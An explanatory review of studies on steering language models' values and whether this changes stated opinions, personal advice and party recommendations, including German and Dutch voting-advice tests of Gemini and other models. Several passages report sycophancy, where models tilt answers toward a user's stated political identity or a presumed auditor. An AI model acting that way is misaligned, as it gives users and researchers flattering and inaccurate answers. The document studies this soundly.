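# Voting, policy and personal advice from language models steered toward particular values

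## What does it mean to steer a model's values, and what would count as different advice?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a person types. Steering a model means changing the values it expresses. Telling it to speak as a conservative, telling it that the user is a conservative, or training it further can each change its answers to questions of opinion. But many people ask a chatbot for a recommendation, such as which party to vote for or whether to take a job, and a model whose opinions have shifted may or may not recommend anything different.

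Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each have a secure job at a large firm and a chance to work independently, with the same savings and rent. Ana has told the model that independence matters most to her, and Ben has told it that safety matters most to him. Both ask whether to leave their jobs. The model might tell Ana to leave and Ben to stay, tell both to stay, or tell both that the choice depends on their priorities, which is true but which they already knew.

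In one exchange in *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of whose values prevail in long conversations, the user has a stable job and a chance to do something more independent. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ends its first reply by advising a decision that fits the user's "priorities and risk tolerance". By the seventh turn, the user is still weighing freedom against constant worry about money.

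People routinely ask language models for personal advice. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. About 6% of those included requests for personal guidance, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, and 26% of the guidance conversations concerned work and careers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, searched 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for personal advice requests in which two important values conflicted. They found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved such a conflict. That is a quarter, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

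### Ways of steering a model

Ben steers the model with a plain statement about himself. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, tests such self-descriptions with sentences that begin "I am a". It also points out that users can supply them unintentionally, because custom instructions and memory of past sessions carry personal details into new conversations. A sentence such as "You are a conservative" assigns a persona to the model instead of the user. Developers usually write such personas into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

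A persona such as "a conservative" is an imprecise guide to a person's choices, since many conservatives quit secure jobs. A value profile is more exact because it lists how important each of a set of values is to one person. A prompt can include the whole list or only the entries relevant to the question.

Steering can also bypass the prompt. While a model writes, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, its internal state. For activation steering, researchers collect pairs of texts in which one expresses a value and the other does not, record the internal state for each, and compute the direction that separates them. They then add that direction to the state as the model writes:

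new state = old state + strength × direction

The added term pushes the text toward the value, and a larger strength pushes harder, until the writing starts to become incoherent. Fine-tuning goes further and trains the model again on chosen examples. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used both methods. To fine-tune the model, they showed it pairs of advice, one expressing a value and one not, and trained it to prefer the first. They left the original network unchanged and trained a small add-on for each value, which they could switch on for a user who cared about that value.

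Many of these experiments use a scheme from psychology in which Ana's independence is called self-direction and Ben's safety is called security. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out its ten basic values. Self-direction is independent thought and action, and security is the safety and stability of society, relationships and self. Achievement is personal success through competence as society judges it, and benevolence is care for the people one deals with often. The values form a circle. One action can serve two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. Self-direction and security are on opposing sides, which makes a job decision like Ana's a convenient test. A refined version of the theory divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values, splitting security, for instance,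 into personal and societal security.

The questionnaire for the refined version has 57 items. Each item describes someone, as in "It is important to her to have a good time", and the respondent says how similar that person is to them. The score for a value is the average over its items. Advice depends on how a value ranks against the same person's other values, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh subtract each person's overall average from their score for each value. Suppose Ben and another respondent both rate security at 5, but Ben averages 4 across everything and the other respondent averages 5.5. Security then scores +1 for Ben and −0.5 for the other respondent, who cares about it less than about most other things.

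For votes, the nearest counterpart is the voting advice application, a website that compares a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates and ranks them by closeness. Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?* explains that Germany's Wahl-O-Mat uses 38 statements and gives double weight to those the voter marks as important. smartvote's *Voting recommendation* describes a Swiss site that compares voters with individual candidates. Researchers can compare a chatbot's party recommendation with such an outside ranking, but nobody publishes one for a personal question like the one about Ana's job.

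### Where a change can appear

Steering a model toward a value such as security can change the opinions it states, the option it picks from a short list, the recommendation it writes in free text, or only the wording around an unchanged recommendation. A change in one of these does not guarantee a change in another, and experiments that sound alike often measure different effects.

A stated opinion is the answer to a direct question, such as whether a steady income matters more than freedom at work. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, to four models and compared the replies with those of people in the country that the prompt mentioned. The experiment measured the models' answers about religion, work or trust in institutions, and did not include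 users with a decision to make.

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of a few listed answers. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, 2026) asked models which of two groups of people they would rather save and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". They did the same with two existing sets of questions, one about social stereotypes and one about everyday dilemmas. A short cue favouring one side, usually a single sentence, changed how often the models picked an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the set. Forced choices are easy to count, but they are a poor guide to ordinary chats, where the model can also answer "it depends".

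Open-ended advice has no list of options, so a reader has to work out what the model is recommending. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give an example in which a user has an offer of a six-month, fully funded residency to make a series about street vendors. Twice a week the user currently coordinates medicine deliveries and rides for three older neighbours, and gives a sister's newborn twins their late bottle. According to the questionnaire, the user strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and control of resources. The model recommended staying when it had no personal information, and also when the prompt gave the user's age, gender, party and ethnicity. Every version that used the user's values recommended the residency. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen. The test also differed from Ana and Ben's chatbot, because its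 instructions told the model to take a clear side and forbade it to call both options equally good.

A model's wording can change while its recommendation stays the same. It might tell both users to keep their jobs, Ben because his income is safe and Ana because savings will buy her freedom later. Ana may well feel that the model has listened to her, but it has given her the same advice as it gave Ben. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deliberately separates the reasoning from the recommendation. Two of the AI advisors in its experiment reason from the participant's own values, but only one also recommends the option those values favour. Automatic scoring can easily miss this difference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model judge (a language model that scores another model's text) rate which values a reply expressed, and they instructed it to give no credit for merely naming a value. But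 the judge rated the reasoning along with the recommended action, so a higher score does not by itself mean that the recommendation changed.

### Counting changed recommendations

Pairs like Ana and Ben offer a simple way to measure whether advice changes with values. The researcher writes two prompts that are identical except for the values and, before running them, records which option each set of values favours. Here, independence favours leaving and security favours staying. If the model tells Ana to leave and Ben to stay, the recommendation changed in the direction of the values. If it tells Ana to stay and Ben to leave, the recommendation changed against them, and if both get the same recommendation, nothing changed. The researcher counts a pair separately if either reply lacks a recommendation, whether the model refused or discussed both sides without choosing. The score is the share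 of all pairs in which the recommendation changed in the direction of the values.

Here are invented results for two models on 100 pairs each.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed in the direction of the values | 36 | 27 |
| Changed against the values | 4 | 3 |
| Same recommendation both times | 30 | 15 |
| No recommendation in at least one reply | 30 | 55 |
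| Score over all 100 pairs | 36% | 27% |
| Score after dropping pairs without a recommendation | 51% | 60% |

Model A succeeds on 36 of 100 pairs. Dropping the 30 pairs without a recommendation raises its score from 36% to 51% (36 of 70), even though its answers are the same. Model B declines more than half the time, so dropping those pairs raises its score from 27% to 60% (27 of 45), which puts it ahead of Model A. The 60% could be defended as a measure of how Model B behaves once it commits to an answer, but someone who wants to know what Ana can expect when she asks needs the 27%.

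Dropping the pairs means assuming that they would have split like the rest, which may be wrong. If Model A had to recommend something every time, and its other answers stayed the same, its score could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 30 dropped pairs followed the values, to 66%, if all of them did. For Model B the range is 27% to 82%, which is too wide to tell us much. It also matters whether both replies in a pair lacked a recommendation or only one. If the model answers Ben and declines to answer Ana, it has treated them differently because of their values, and neither percentage in the table shows this.

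Published studies handle invalid replies in different ways. Blandfort and colleagues discard them, while Wedgwood and colleagues report the share of usable answers next to the result. Their main score measures how much closer a prompt brought a model's answers to those of real survey respondents. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.075, but it gave a usable answer to only 79.0% of the questions in that condition. GPT-5.4 scored 0.073 and answered 96.7%, so Gemini's slightly higher score is weak evidence that it did better.

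Some replies lack a recommendation by design. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor chatbots for compliance, includes a sample reply to someone choosing between a start-up and a stable company. The reply lists considerations and tells the user that "There is no universal right answer". It earns the full score of 1.0 because it applies no pressure, exploits no weakness, presents the options evenly and encourages the user to decide alone. By that standard, Model B's 55 empty pairs could count as its best replies. They are also the clearest examples of generic advice, which stays much the same whatever values the model or the user has been given.

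The direction of a change matters as much as whether there is one. In the Wedgwood experiment, telling Qwen3-235B which country the user came from moved its answers by 0.169 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on average the answers ended up very slightly further from those of people in that country. Blandfort and colleagues found that 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in their life-saving dilemmas went in the opposite direction to the cue, compared with only 0.2% in their everyday dilemmas, where the cues appealed to values.

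Some changes are also due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Blandfort and colleagues ran their neutral prompts twice to check this, and the choice rates differed by 1.1 to 2.5 points, far less than the effect of the cues. The table allows a rougher check, because random flips would fall about equally often in either direction if the values had no influence. Model A made 36 changes toward the values and 4 away from them, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Subtracting the 4 gives a more cautious score of 32%.

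Pairs are useful because checking only whether each user got fitting advice can reward a model that ignores the user. A model that advises everyone to stay will look well matched to Ben, and its advice would suit half of all users on a balanced test, but it scores zero on the pair measure.

A score of 100% would not be ideal either. If Ana has debts and no savings, staying may be the better advice for her too, however much she loves independence. Someone also has to decide in advance which option a set of values favours, and reasonable people will disagree about that for family quarrels or moral dilemmas. The measure works best on questions where the facts don't settle the choice and the values clearly favour different options.

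### The model's values and the user's

So far the values have belonged to Ana and Ben. Now suppose the developer has also told the model, in its system prompt, that it is a cautious adviser who puts security first. Ana asks her question and the model tells her to stay. That reply is a success if the aim was for the model to adopt the values in the system prompt, but a failure if the aim was to serve Ana, so we can't score it without specifying whose values the test is about.

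*AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins, takes two terms from earlier work, "personalization" for fitting replies to a user and "role-playing" for making the model act as someone. Wedgwood and colleagues add forecasting, in which the model predicts what a certain kind of person would answer. For factual questions the framing should make no difference. A model asked if a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive should give the same answer whether it plays her, talks to her or makes a prediction about her. In their study, answers to questions of value did differ between framings, and for three of the four models forecasting brought the answers closest to those of real people. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the persona describes a hotel guest, and the model has to recommend a room to a business traveller whose company pays for everything, or to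 a student on a tight budget. Playing the student would be a different task, though the description of the student could be almost identical.

In practice, one prompt often contains both the values assigned to the model and the user's own values. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, put the user's political identity in the system prompt, which they also used when assigning the model a political role. An instruction like "answer from a conservative perspective" is even more ambiguous because it could describe the role the model should play or the kind of answer the user prefers. Knowing the steering method doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose values from the user's questionnaire to give that user fitting advice, but applied them by altering the model's internal state, which looks like giving the model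 values of its own.

The experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that the two kinds of influence are also separate in the models' behaviour. They gave five models a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning role and varied what the user disclosed. The role explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in where the replies stood on a left–right scale, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion then moved them. A right-leaning role therefore moves a model's replies to the right without much changing how far the user shifts them. The replies were commentary on news items, so this is evidence about stated opinions and might not apply to advice.

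Fu and colleagues treat the user's influence on a model's replies as a fault. They call it sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh count it as success when replies follow the user. The two positions are partly compatible. Someone who asks for an analysis of clean-air rules should not get a different one for being a Republican. But Ana's love of independence is part of the problem she wants advice on, so advice that ignores it is worse. User-facing steerability, the degree to which users who state their values get recommendations that follow from them, is therefore desirable in Ana's case but not in the analysis of clean-air rules.

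Deciding what counts as different advice also requires attention to what the user has said. In one condition, Fu and colleagues described the user as a "Committed Conservative" and then had that user argue for a left-leaning position. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model, moved 6.9 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10. The exact figure is uncertain because the model judges agreed with one another less in this condition than in the others. Still, the reply matched the label and went against the view the user had just argued for.

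## How far do a model's stated opinions move when it is given an identity or a moral outlook?

Naming a political identity or moral outlook in the prompt usually shifts a model's stated opinions by between a tenth and a third of the scale. These figures are only loosely comparable because some experiments measure the shift from the model's default answers, while others measure the gap between its answers under two opposite identities. The shifted answers often differ greatly from what the person described in the prompt would say.

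### Political identities

The early evidence comes from *GermanPartiesQA*, for which Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) collected 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from eleven German elections between 2021 and 2023, along with the parties' official answers. They had six models reply "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each statement. A model earned one point for giving the same answer as a party, half a point if only one of them was neutral, and nothing for the opposite answer. The model's match with that party is its total score, expressed as a percentage.

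They then repeated the test with personas on ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model when the study appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. Each persona gave the name, party, gender, birth year and education of a party's leader in parliament, in one version beginning "I am" and another beginning "You are". With "I am Friedrich Merz", the model's match with his party, the conservative CDU/CSU, rose by 8.7 points.

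| Politician's party | Match with own party, no persona | With "I am" | With "You are" | Best-matching party with "I am" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 | Greens (68.9) |
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 | CDU/CSU |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 | Greens |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 | FDP |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 | FDP (62.9) |
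| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 | Greens (69.6) |

Averaged over the six politicians, the "I am" prompt raised the match between the model's answers and the politician's own party by 8.9 points, and the "You are" prompt by 8.6. Batzner and colleagues had expected "You are" to replace the model's own leanings completely, but it didn't. Merz would presumably match his party almost perfectly, so the "I am" prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap. For three of the six politicians, the answers matched another party better than their own, although the two parties were nearly tied for the Left's leader. The AfD leader's persona produced answers that matched both the FDP and the CDU/CSU about eight points better than the AfD.

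The model treated a user's identity much like an identity of its own. The prompt required "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" without specifying whose opinion to give, so when a user introduced himself as Friedrich Merz, the model could reasonably answer on his behalf. Batzner and colleagues preferred to call the effect personalization instead of sycophancy, partly because a test like this can't detect flattery.

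Newer models still shift their stated opinions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions before collecting data and tested ten models on disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part of the study, they put a short user biography before each question from national election surveys. In one example, the user is a Black man in his forties with a secondary education who asks about American military aid to Israel. The two versions of the prompt differ only in whether he calls himself liberal or conservative.

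On a five-point scale, the gap between a model's answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, or 15% to 37% of the scale's four-point range. The answers varied mainly with the user's stated ideology, which accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation that the other attributes left unexplained. Race, gender, age and education each accounted for less than 2%.

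The two closed models in this comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, shifted less than any of the open ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added the closed models after registering the study, and refusals complicate the comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the biography prompts at the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer to only 59% even after retries, with more answers missing for conservative users, and the researchers left it out of this comparison. The effect of ideology remained when they compared only the questions that a model had answered for users of each ideology.

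Users can also reveal their politics through vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and asked the same question with the wording changed to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Across all topics, swaps like this moved the answers by 0.74 points on average. Open models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The effects also appeared in free-text answers scored by three model judges.

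Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, but this is harder to interpret. For example, one free-text question is how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from Americans, and a model that simply answers it will sound opposed to immigration. In the multiple-choice version, a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would also show an effect, because it would agree with both sides' claims.

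Such results complicate the common finding that language models lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three standard political questionnaires and varied only the stated identity of the person asking. They concluded from 30,990 responses that such audits partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the apparent identity of the person testing it. A model's "default" opinion may therefore already be tailored to a presumed researcher.

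Larger models seem to shift further. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models, now fairly old, answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 personas. The test has 62 propositions and places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Adding the label "right leaning authoritarian" to the personas moved Qwen2.5-72B 5.6 points to the right and 6.9 points toward authoritarian. The version with a tenth as many parameters moved only 1.6 and 1.4 points.

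The label "left leaning libertarian" had a weaker effect on the large models, probably because they started out on that side and had less room to move. It pushed three of the four small models to the economic right, contrary to its intended meaning. They may have responded to the word "libertarian", which in American usage often means favouring free markets.

### Moral outlooks

A user asking for help may not mention a political party, but may well say that fairness or tradition matters to them. Several studies build moral outlooks for models from moral foundations theory, which groups moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, liberals emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

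Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models a completed moral questionnaire and told them the answers were their own. The answers endorsed a value in one version and rejected it in the other. The models then took the Political Compass Test. Endorsing fairness instead of rejecting it moved the models 6.5 points to the economic left on average, and endorsing authority moved them 6.8 points toward the authoritarian end. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the greatest overall benefit, moved them 2.4 points to the right and 2.0 toward the authoritarian end.

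These shifts are large partly because the comparison is extreme. Hardly anyone rejects fairness outright, and the gap between the two prompts is much wider than the gap between an average voter and one who cares about fairness a little more. The models mostly lean left without any moral prompt, so much of the 6.5-point shift may come from the prompt that rejects fairness.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the test to 100 people. Those who mostly chose the utilitarian answer to moral dilemmas were 0.8 points further to the economic right than the others, and 1.9 points more authoritarian. The models shifted in the same direction, by about the same amount on the social axis but three times as much on the economic one. The study's design may explain some of that exaggeration, because people needed only a majority of utilitarian answers to count as utilitarian, while the models received only utilitarian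 answers. The human comparison covered only utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, so it doesn't show whether the larger shifts for fairness and authority are realistic.

The size of the shift also depended on whose values the prompt described. For authority, the shift was 6.8 points when the values were the model's own, 7.5 when the model predicted another person's answers, and 9.3 when it played a political strategist choosing positions to attract a voter with those values. But attracting a voter is a different task from giving that voter good advice.

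*Moral Priming* (Kwakernaak, 2026), a Leiden bachelor's thesis, attributed the values to the user. A language model wrote 160 short self-descriptions of undecided Dutch voters, with five versions for each combination of the five foundations and five for a neutral voter with no clear views. One voter, for example, values "order and tradition" and respects the authorities when they do their job well. Four models then answered the 30 statements of StemWijzer, the main Dutch voting advice application, on behalf of each voter, without seeing any party names. Kwakernaak afterwards calculated which of 24 parties each set of answers matched.

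The voters' values clearly affected the answers. Voters who valued care or fairness usually matched most closely with GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, while those who valued loyalty, authority or purity matched with a different group of parties. The choice of model also mattered. The right-wing PVV was among the three best matches for 96 of Gemini's 160 voters, compared with 46 to 53 for each of the other models. D66, a progressive liberal party with many seats in parliament, was in the top three for 38 of Claude's voters and none of Mistral's.

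One reason is that a few sentences about values leave most policy questions open, and the models answered those questions differently. Claude answered "neutral" 35% of the time and Grok only 10%. The models took positions even for the neutral voters, whose descriptions gave no basis for any. Only Gemini and Grok ever stayed neutral on all 30 statements, and they rarely did so. If a voter describes their values but not their views on an issue such as nitrogen rules, some of the model's answers will reflect its own leanings.

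In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, two personas for each of the ten Schwartz values. One persona had three traits that express the value, such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction, and the other had three opposing traits. The model answered the 57-item questionnaire 300 times as each persona and 300 times as "a neutral individual".

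Every persona built to express a value scored higher on it than the neutral persona, and every opposing persona scored lower. This was almost guaranteed, since a model told that it loves independence only has to repeat this in the questionnaire. The effects on other values are more informative. A persona opposed to self-direction answered much like personas that favour security, conformity and tradition, which lie opposite self-direction on the circle of values. The model had evidently learned how these values go together in people. Hyland and colleagues compared the personas using test statistics, which show that the differences were not due to chance but not how many points the scores moved.

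Security was the exception. Relative to their other values, the persona built to value security still scored lower on societal security than people typically do, and the persona built to reject security scored higher on personal security. A model's answers can therefore shift in the right direction from its default and still misrepresent someone like Ben, who puts safety first.

The format of the questionnaire also affects how consistent the answers appear. When Hyland and colleagues put all 57 items in one prompt, without a value persona, 16 of the 19 value scales passed a standard test of internal consistency, but none passed when each item had its own prompt. The test checks whether a run that scores high on one item about a value also scores high on the others. With separate prompts, the model couldn't see its other answers, so nothing could link the answers within a run, and the failure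 isn't evidence that the model's values are unstable. But passing with a single prompt may show only that the model keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

### Do the answers move toward real people?

Wedgwood and colleagues provide the most direct check by comparing 21,008 model responses with real people's answers to the World Values Survey. They used nationality as the cue, so the experiment tests how well models use an identity in general, not how they handle a political or moral one. For GPT-5.4, adding "I am from [country]" moved the answers by 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.007 closer to the answers of people in that country. Asking in the local language without naming a country had already moved them by 0.137. Asking the model to forecast how people in that country would answer moved its answers by 0.261 and brought them 0.073 closer.

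Even a perfect forecaster would leave a gap on this measure, because the model gives one answer and a country's people give many. Still, most of the movement did not bring the model closer to the people it was meant to resemble. The movement helped most on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and least on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, overestimated trust in India and underestimated it in China. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little or got worse. With Qwen3-235B, about 40% of the answers for those three countries moved away from the survey results, and only about a quarter moved closer. The models apparently capture the broad contrasts between cultures but overshoot when only a small correction is needed.

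*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports consistently smaller errors in simulated survey responses when personas are built from values than when they are built from attributes such as age, gender, education or nationality. Adding nationality to a value-based persona made only a modest difference, presumably because the values already conveyed most of the same information.

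In all of these experiments, the model fills in a questionnaire or comments on an issue, and no user receives a recommendation. The man asking about military aid to Israel gets a number from one to five. Kwakernaak's undecided voters come closest to getting advice, but Kwakernaak matched their answers to parties, and no model had to tell a voter which party to choose. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that values expressed in a questionnaire might not persist in more realistic settings.

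## Do chatbots recommend the party that a voting advice application would?

Voters can ask a chatbot which party to choose instead of filling in a voting advice application's questionnaire. In a Dutch panel survey described in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, and another 18.6% said they might.

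The results of two tests of chatbots' voting advice seem to conflict. In a German study, Gemini chose the same party as a standard matching formula for just under 70% of voters. In a Dutch test, four chatbots put one of the same two parties first more than half the time, although fifteen parties held seats in parliament. Both tests used the voter's political positions, so both measure user-facing steerability.

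### How an application computes a match

Voting advice applications need a way to measure how close a party is to a voter. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a common version of the calculation:

congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|, summed over the issues i

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position on it, and wᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. A party that agrees with the voter on every issue scores zero. Each disagreement lowers the score, and does so more on issues the voter considers more important. The party with the score closest to zero is the best match.

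Take a voter who stands at 4 on taxes, 9 on immigration and 6 on climate. Higher numbers mean lower taxes, stricter immigration rules and more priority for economic growth over climate protection. The voter gives the three issues weights of 2, 5 and 3. Party A stands at 5, 10 and 8, and party B at 6, 7 and 6. Their total weighted distances from the voter are:

Party A: 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13

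Party B: 2 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 14

A wins narrowly. Now suppose climate matters as much to this voter as immigration, so the third weight rises from 3 to 5. A's distance grows to 17, while B's stays at 14 because B agrees exactly with the voter on climate. The recommendation switches to B, even though the voter's positions haven't changed.

An application's designers can cause the same kind of switch. They decide which questions to ask, whether to use weights and how to measure distance, and each decision can change the winner for this voter.

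| Method | Distance to A | Distance to B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three issues count equally | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Weights 2, 5, 3 | 13 | 14 | A |
| Weights 2, 5, 5 | 17 | 14 | B |
| Weights 2, 5, 5, with each distance squared | 27 | 28 | A |
| Weights 2, 5, with no question on climate | 7 | 14 | A |

Squaring makes a gap of two points count four times as much as a gap of one. B has two such gaps and A has one, so squaring hurts B more. None of these methods is obviously wrong. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier work by Louwerse and Rosema and by Wagner and Ruusuvirta for the general point that the matching method affects which party an application recommends. The problem is probably worse for Switzerland's smartvote, which ranks individual candidates. With so many candidates, many scores will be close, and a small change of method can reorder the list.

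A chatbot that disagrees with one application may therefore agree with another, so perfect agreement with any single one is too strict a standard. But a voting advice application has two advantages over a chatbot. Anyone can look up its method and criticise it, and it always gives the same result for the same answers.

### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza, political scientists at LUISS University in Rome, used data from a survey conducted after Germany's February 2025 federal election. They included the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted. Each had given a position on taxes, immigration and climate and rated the importance of each issue.

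They built an "expert model" to stand in for a voting advice application such as Wahl-O-Mat. It applies the formula above to seven parties, using positions from a 2024 survey in which political scientists placed each party on matching scales. The model uses three broad issues instead of Wahl-O-Mat's 38 specific statements.

Gemini 3 Flash received the voters in tables of 20, along with the wording of the questions. The prompt did not include the parties' positions, so the model had to supply them itself. It had to fill in the last column with the one party each person should vote for and write nothing else. This format did not allow the model to decline to name a party, as chatbots often do in ordinary conversation.

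Gemini and the expert model chose the same party for just under 70% of the voters. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole test, the two agreed for 67%. Gemini changed its own recommendation between the two runs for 15% of the voters.

Chance can't explain most of the disagreement, though. Gemini's recommendation differed from the expert model's for about 32% of voters in the first run and 33% in the second, while its own two recommendations differed for only 15%. So between 18% and 25% of voters got the same party from Gemini both times but would have got a different one from the expert model. Each party's overall share of recommendations was also almost identical in the two runs.

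Atkinson and Saproza also compared Gemini's choice with the party each person had voted for. If our example voter, with the original weights, had voted for B and Gemini had recommended A, following the advice would have raised congruence by one point, from −14 to −13. For just over half of the real voters, Gemini's choice had higher congruence than the party they voted for. For just over a third it was the same party, and for about 12% it had lower congruence. The average gain in congruence was 7.84 points, roughly what a voter would gain by switching to a party 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance.

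Almost any method that looks only at taxes, immigration and climate should pick a party closer to voters' views on those issues than the party they voted for. People also vote on pensions, foreign policy or whether they trust the candidate, and some avoid a party because of its reputation. Atkinson and Saproza accept this and call the gain an initial test. It shows that Gemini made sensible use of the information, but not that half of German voters chose the wrong party.

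The gains by party are consistent with this. Other things being equal, people who had voted for Die Linke, the Left party, gained about 9.5 points more than CDU/CSU voters, and voters of the BSW, a recent breakaway from Die Linke, gained about 10.1 points more. Some of these people may have misjudged their party, but many probably chose it for reasons that the three questions did not cover. AfD voters gained the least, because their party was already close to them on these issues.

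### Who would gain from the advice?

The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most. Atkinson and Saproza consider this the most encouraging result because existing voting advice applications mainly attract people who are young, highly educated and already interested in politics.

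The gap between Gemini's choice and the best available party was about the same at every level of education and political interest. Less educated or less interested voters had more to gain from its recommendations because the parties they had voted for were further from their own positions. An ordinary voting advice application would presumably help them at least as much if they used one, so the case for a chatbot depends on whether it would reach them.

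Older voters in the German study also gained more from the advice than younger ones, although Gemini was slightly more likely to miss their best party. But in the Dutch survey, only 5.9% of people aged 55 and over said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, about a third of the share among those under 35. These are intentions from another country, but they suggest that chatbots would at first reach much the same age group as the existing applications.

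### Too much AfD, too little Die Linke

Gemini's mistakes favored some parties over others. It recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, while the expert model recommended it to about 19% and just under 15% said they had voted for it. It recommended Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% in the expert model, and rarely recommended the BSW.

When the chatbots recommended the wrong party, it was usually on the same side of politics as the expected one. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model had matched with the CDU/CSU or the economically liberal FDP. On the left, the chatbots recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the voters whom the expert model had matched with Die Linke. But they also recommended the CDU/CSU to a significant number of expected SPD voters, and the AfD to a sizeable share of expected BSW voters. The BSW is hard to assign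 to either side, so the views of a voter who fits it point a model toward both.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes. One is that the AfD gets a great deal of media and academic attention, so its name probably appeared far more often in Gemini's training data than those of Die Linke or the BSW. Another is that Gemini may place the parties differently than the experts do. If its training data made the CDU/CSU look more moderate on immigration than the experts think it is, Gemini would recommend the AfD to people who want strict rules.

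Gemini may also have used a different definition of a good match. Some political scientists argue that voters prefer parties that take their side forcefully over parties that hold exactly their position. Suppose a voter and a moderate party are both at 8 on immigration, and a hardline party is at 11. The formula above picks the moderate party because its distance from the voter is zero. A directional rule instead multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of 6 by the party's distance from it, provided both are on the same side. The moderate party then scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the hardline party 2 × 5 = 10, so this rule picks the hardline party.

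A directional rule would explain why recommendations moved from the CDU/CSU to the AfD. But it should also have moved recommendations for left-wing voters from the SPD to Die Linke, and they moved the other way. Fame better explains the shift on the left, where the larger and better-known party gained. It is less convincing on the right, since the CDU/CSU is also well known. Perhaps both were at work, or perhaps Gemini's information about the parties differed from the experts' in ways that neither explains. Putting the experts' party positions in the prompt would test whether Gemini's knowledge of the parties was the problem. If it was, the surplus of AfD recommendations should disappear. If the surplus remained, the fault would lie in how Gemini combines the information.

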